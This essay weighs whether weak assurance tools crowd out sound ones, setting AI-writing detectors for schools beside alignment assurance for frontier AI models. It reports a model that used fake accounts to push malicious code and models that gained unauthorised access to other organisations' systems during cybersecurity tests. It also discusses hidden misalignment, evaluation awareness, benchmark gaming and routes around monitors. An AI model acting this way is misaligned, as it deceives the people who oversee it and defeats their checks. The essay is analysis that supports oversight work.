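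The disagreement is about whether a weak standard gets stricter over time. Financial auditing became stricter, but TRUSTe's membership got worse over eight years. The pressure to improve came from legislation in American auditing and from a state auditor in New York, both outside the relationship between assessor and client. TRUSTe had no such supervisor, and the FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation. An imperfect standard is therefore a reasonable start if an outsider has the power to inspect the work and demand changes. Otherwise, the critics have the better argument, because the companies that gain from a lenient certificate also pay for it.

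### What a certificate for detectors could look like

A useful certificate for a detector would give its false positive rates for native and non-native writers and the share of AI writing it misses. It would also name the version, threshold and kind of text tested. The certifier would keep its test essays secret, since a vendor could otherwise train its product on them, and would repeat the test after each major update. Fathom makes the same point about retesting AI systems in general, since they may behave differently a month after they pass.

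A group of buyers is well placed to organise this. It could appoint the tester, charge every vendor that wants to bid the same fee, have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests, and publish all the results. By the earlier estimates, collecting 600 essays and scanning them once costs about $6,550, or about $156 each if split among the roughly 42 institutions that used the Ontario purchasing group's agreements. Adding separate samples for different groups of writers, AI-written texts and repeat tests would multiply the total several times, but it would still be much less than a single large district's contract.

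Each school would still need to check that the result holds for its own students, but a smaller test would be enough to catch a large discrepancy. If a certified detector flags none of 60 essays that students wrote under supervision, the school can rule out a false positive rate above about 5%, though it can't confirm a rate as low as 0.5%.

A certificate would do little for students at a school that already knows its detector makes mistakes and finds it worth buying anyway. A minimum standard would matter more for them. In the repair-market experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, such a standard helped far more than competition did. A school system or joint purchaser could set an equivalent rule that no member may buy a detector without a current certificate below the policy cap.

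## Do weak tools crowd out sound assurance of AI alignment?

Nobody has shown that they do. A weak tool could crowd out a sound one by taking the budget, setting a low price, satisfying a requirement so that nobody looks further, or failing so badly that people stop trusting any assurance. For AI alignment, there is some evidence that weak assessments satisfy requirements, but very little for the other three effects. A simpler explanation for much of the shortage of sound assurance is that researchers don't yet know how to assure alignment well.

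### Why alignment is harder to assure than authorship

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims people intend. Alignment assurance is evidence that it does so, including when nobody is watching. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones, which developers also use for their own research. A misaligned model used this way could deliberately do poor safety research or plant flaws in code. If it were good at hiding this, it would look well behaved in tests.

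A university can test an AI-writing detector on essays from before ChatGPT, because it knows that people wrote them. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI models known to have secretly worked against their developers on a large scale. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done. But a model that developed hidden aims in ordinary training might conceal them differently, so nobody knows how often these methods would miss the worst failures.

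Without that rate, it is hard to say what a clean result is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and *d* the chance that the tests would reveal them. If the tests find nothing, the probability becomes

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. A clean test result looks the same to the tester whether the tests are strong or weak, but it lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests would reveal 90% of misaligned systems, and only to about 8% if they would reveal 20%.

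More tests don't necessarily help. By the rule of three, 3,000 scenarios without misconduct put the upper limit on the rate of misconduct at 0.1%, but only if the model behaves in real work as it does in tests. Models sometimes recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). This problem doesn't arise with a student's essay, which reads the same whether or not anyone is testing the detector.

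A good test result can also be ambiguous if the model may have known it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be better training or awareness of being tested. Better training should also improve the models' behavior in real use, but awareness of a test might not.

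Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and the company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

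Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. Anthropic might not have noticed the original gap if it hadn't been preparing for an outsider, who could not have noticed it without access. The wider search is more reassuring, although it relied on Claude to judge records of Claude's own conduct.

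### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models. The August 2026 report covers the models it had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents.

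Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for this estimate with eight claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs the company would notice. If that is right, the fact that no sabotage was observed is good evidence that little or none occurred.

Another claim is that Anthropic would probably stop most harmful plans in time, since a model would have to make many attempts and monitoring would detect at least one. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being caught, monitoring would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the attempts might not be independent, because a model that had found a way around the monitor could use it every time. This claim therefore also depends on the models lacking covert capabilities.

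Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", but does not claim to have ruled misalignment out. If severe hidden misalignment did exist, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes, and that dangerous traits could appear suddenly as models grow.

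In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

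These judgements are compatible, because a model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan unnoticed is fairly safe whatever its aims are. But that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about later models.

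The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusion in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for this, since the review was unflattering, but when companies hold a veto, readers see only the reviews that companies allow.

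Anthropic has since offered more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR had begun the October review before this arrangement.

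An evaluator may see evidence that the public doesn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing, but readers can't fully check the basis for those conclusions.

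Outside reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic about AI's effect on research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's general approach as a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. On this view, an imperfect risk report would encourage better ones instead of crowding them out. Some evidence supports this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and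 OpenAI joined Anthropic to examine whether AI agents could escape control inside their companies. But their participation doesn't show that Anthropic's example persuaded them.

### Do weak tools take the money?

None of the purchases by schools and universities shows an organisation cutting a sound assurance programme to pay for a weaker product, which would be the clearest evidence of crowding out through budgets. Cal State spent $163,000 on AI detection in 2025. Without that purchase, it would be very unlikely to have spent the money on an alignment audit of a frontier model, but it might have paid for supervised exams or teaching staff. Detectors may therefore crowd out other ways of protecting academic integrity.

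Weak tools are not the reason money for independent assessment of frontier models is scarce. Tech Policy Press describes growing demand for such assessments but no suitable way to fund them. Philanthropy has filled part of the gap, but it is unpredictable and insufficient. Crowding out could still happen inside a developer if researchers worked on easy tests instead of harder investigations. Outsiders would need staffing and spending records to detect that.

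Weak tools can also crowd out sound assurance by setting a low price. Evidence of this would be auditors who offered a thorough assessment and lost the work to a cheaper, less thorough rival. Pollution auditing in Gujarat is a good example from another industry, since factories there paid auditors less than an honest audit cost.

Frontier developers can get outside evaluations without paying for them, as when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The evaluation examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research and did not attempt to assess alignment.

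A developer that can get a respected evaluator's report for free may be less willing to pay for a deeper one. But working without pay removes a conflict of interest, and METR was open about what it had left out. No paid alignment auditor is known to have lost a contract because METR worked for free.

### Why good auditors might disappear even with public money

*Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) uses a game theory model to show how a government could pay for audits and still get poor ones. Every AI company in the model must work with an auditor. A good auditor spends heavily on tools and staff and loses 1 unit per client, while a poor auditor breaks even and never detects anything. The government can't tell them apart, much like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market.

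The companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to work safely, which is slower than working unsafely. In the cases of most interest, a company works safely only if its auditor is good. The table shows what an auditor earns per client in these cases under different payment rules, when the payment is 1.2.

| Government's payment rule | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
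| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Same payment to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to every auditor, taken back if it missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying every auditor the same leaves the bad auditor ahead of the good one by 1. Companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so under a bounty that auditor catches nobody and earns nothing, even though having the government pay only for results looks more efficient. Good auditors then stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, nearly all the auditors ended up bad, and raising the bounty didn't help.

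The last rule, which the paper calls "vigilant incentives", rewards the good auditor for deterring misconduct. It works if the payment is greater than

1 / (1 − *q*²),

where *q* is the poor auditor's chance of detecting an unsafe company. If *q* is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If poor auditors catch half of unsafe companies, the payment must exceed 1.33, because they lose it less often.

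This rule has drawbacks too. When companies would be unsafe under any auditor, a payment of 1.2 doesn't cover a good auditor's costs. A much larger payment would attract good auditors in those cases too, but it would also slow companies down when the risk was too low to justify the delay.

For alignment, the hardest step is taking the payment back. The government has to discover failures that the auditor missed, and Bova accepts that this requires a strong capacity to monitor the AI market. That is feasible when unsafe work leads to visible incidents, but a model that hid its aims might cause none until it was too late for a refund to matter.

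The model explains how weak audits could outcompete sound ones, but it is not evidence that they have. It also assumes that good auditors exist and that companies can recognise them, but in alignment, even the developer may not know which auditor's methods would expose a hidden failure.

### When a weak result is good enough for the rules

A weak assessment crowds out a sound one most directly when a regulator, board or customer accepts it and asks for nothing more. New York's hiring law allowed something close to this, because an employer could comply with an audit based on random scores. Evidence of the same effect in alignment would be a case where a developer declined a stronger test because a weaker one had already met its obligation.

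In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether popular AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models, measured anything distinct from general ability. They combined dozens of language models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark tracked it. Many tracked it closely. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any extra safety work, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

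A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still be useful, because a more knowledgeable model may give fewer false answers. But the safety score then adds little information beyond the capability score, and it can't be used to detect a danger that grows with capability, such as skill at hiding misconduct.

Those results describe models that are more than two years old. The debate has since turned to whether models learn to do well on the alignment tests themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. If it has, a high score could be worse than uninformative, because it would make people more confident in a model that is no safer.

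Developers have also moved beyond benchmark scores to long written arguments such as Anthropic's. These reveal more, but an inadequate argument can also satisfy a requirement. Anthropic's safety policy required a risk report, but METR found the company's report far from adequate for its most difficult purpose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that part of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

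Still, scrutiny continued after the August report. Anthropic gave METR the internal version, let METR publish its objections, and later granted it more access. The case shows that a developer can meet its own requirement with weak evidence, but it does little to show that this crowded out anything better.

### A scale for how much an audit proves

A common scale could make it harder for a weak audit to pass as a strong one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's findings.

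At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally. At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

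Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's October review relied on one document from the company and seems closer to the bottom of this scale. The arrangement for METR's six staff at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 more closely.

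The proposal also includes several rules that would have helped buyers of detectors. An audit's findings would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true, for instance after a major update. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Governments would require audits of AI systems they buy, and a new body would oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which could gain from such requirements.

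Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A label can make this worse if customers hear only that a company has been audited and not at which level. Even AAL-4 would not settle whether a model is aligned, because it mainly adds confidence in the company's honesty, and an honest company can still be wrong about its own model.

### Have failures discredited sound assurance?

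A prominent failure could lead people to reject good products along with bad ones. Something like this happened when the University of Waterloo rejected all AI-text detectors.

The incidents of 2026 seem so far to have increased interest in outside evaluation of AI alignment rather than crowding it out. Cotra writes that they led to much discussion of giving outside evaluators a larger role, for example in checking companies' promises to slow development. Anthropic's agreement with METR also followed the incidents.

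These were mainly failures of models and test set-ups, however, so they are weak evidence of how people would react if an auditor failed. A better test would be a case where a model did serious harm after an independent auditor had approved it. Financial auditing has had a similar failure. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron's collapse destroyed Andersen, but investors did not give up on audits. The United States created a public board to oversee auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

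### Why few organisations ask for independent assurance

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, concludes in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that organisations use independent assurance less than its value would justify. Demand comes from regulation, legal liability or the expectations of customers and investors, and none of these is yet strong enough. Assessors also have trouble getting access to the systems and documents they need.

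Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises five barriers from the report:

- Many organisations have a poor understanding of the risks of AI.
- Some that understand the risks don't know that independent assurance exists.
- Rules differ between jurisdictions, so organisations wait to see what the law will require.
- Developers worry about exposing their models and trade secrets.
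- Developers already have their own testing teams.

Most of these barriers don't involve crowding out. An organisation that has never heard of independent assurance, for example, hasn't replaced it with a weaker tool. The exception is in-house testing, which can replace outside review. In-house testing may be technically better, since the developer's staff know the model and have full access, but customers and regulators have more reason to doubt the results.

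In another article, Partnership on AI says that demand for assurance is low because the field "has yet to mature", not because organisations that use AI don't care about risk. It adds that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, even though sound assurance depends on it. A client who buys a single assessment before launch and never checks again may be letting a weaker service replace a better one, or may never have intended to pay for monitoring.

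Partnership on AI expects demand for assurance to grow as its quality improves. If so, poor quality is now discouraging buyers, which would harm good assessors as well as bad ones. This is the best available hint that weak assurance holds back sound assurance, although its report covers AI in general, not alignment specifically.

Insurance could eventually increase demand for independent assessment if insurers charged less to cover systems that had been assessed. Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells such insurance and would benefit. But insurers need reliable measurements to set prices, so they face the same shortage of evidence as everyone else. Partnership on AI notes that insurance mainly covers legal liability and doesn't suit every kind of AI risk.

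### Is there anything to crowd out?

Cotra gives the strongest version of the rival explanation. She describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outside evaluators should focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, until it is possible to audit against a standard.

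Weak tools can't crowd out sound alignment assurance if no one can supply it at any price. Crowding out implies that better methods exist but go unused because a weaker product has met the need. If the problem is instead that the science is immature, developers would use better methods once they were available.

The immaturity of the science explains very well why assurance is lacking at the highest levels. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, agree that nobody can yet deliver AAL-3 or AAL-4. Immature science explains less about the lower levels. If AAL-1 is both the peak of current practice and a recommended minimum, some developers presumably get less assurance than auditors can already provide. Limited access, money and demand are more likely reasons for that gap, and weak substitutes could also contribute.

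Weak assurance could also delay research into better methods, because there is less reason to pay for it if a benchmark score or a short review satisfies everyone. We would see evidence of this if developers or funders cut such research because existing tests seemed good enough. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic instead said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents, which suggests that they did not consider their existing methods sufficient.

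Secrecy is a more certain obstacle to sound assurance. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that companies can copy each other's safety methods, independent scientists can form their own views, and everyone can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment because it might speed up competitors. Both positions are reasonable. If faster progress by competitors is dangerous, some evidence about risk can't be published safely, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, much as a school has to trust a vendor's private test.

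### Where the comparison with schools holds and where it fails

Schools and AI developers both make decisions that can partly harm others. A detector's false flags harm honest students, and the public would bear most of the harm from a misaligned model. In both cases the seller holds much of the evidence, and people who rely on the product have trouble judging it. Documents such as a security certificate for a detector or a risk report for a model can also satisfy a procedure without settling the question they are supposed to answer.

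The comparison between detectors and alignment tests fails because a detector's error rate is much easier to measure. A university could check a detector's false positive rate on 600 essays for several thousand dollars, so if it doesn't know the rate, that is largely by choice. A developer can spend far more on alignment tests and still not know how many serious failures they would miss.

A school buys its detector from another company and can refuse to renew, whereas a frontier developer builds the model, runs most of the tests, holds the records and decides whether to use or release the model. Better purchasing rules can help a school because its interests are separate from the vendor's. They would do less for alignment unless regulators, insurers or large customers insisted on evidence from someone other than the developer.

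The most serious errors also differ between AI-writing detectors and alignment tests. The main danger with a detector is a false accusation, which a school can avoid by switching the software off and having students write under supervision. For alignment, the main danger is an undetected failure, which dropping a weak test doesn't prevent. A developer that can't establish whether its model is aligned has to limit what the model can do, delay its release or accept the risk.
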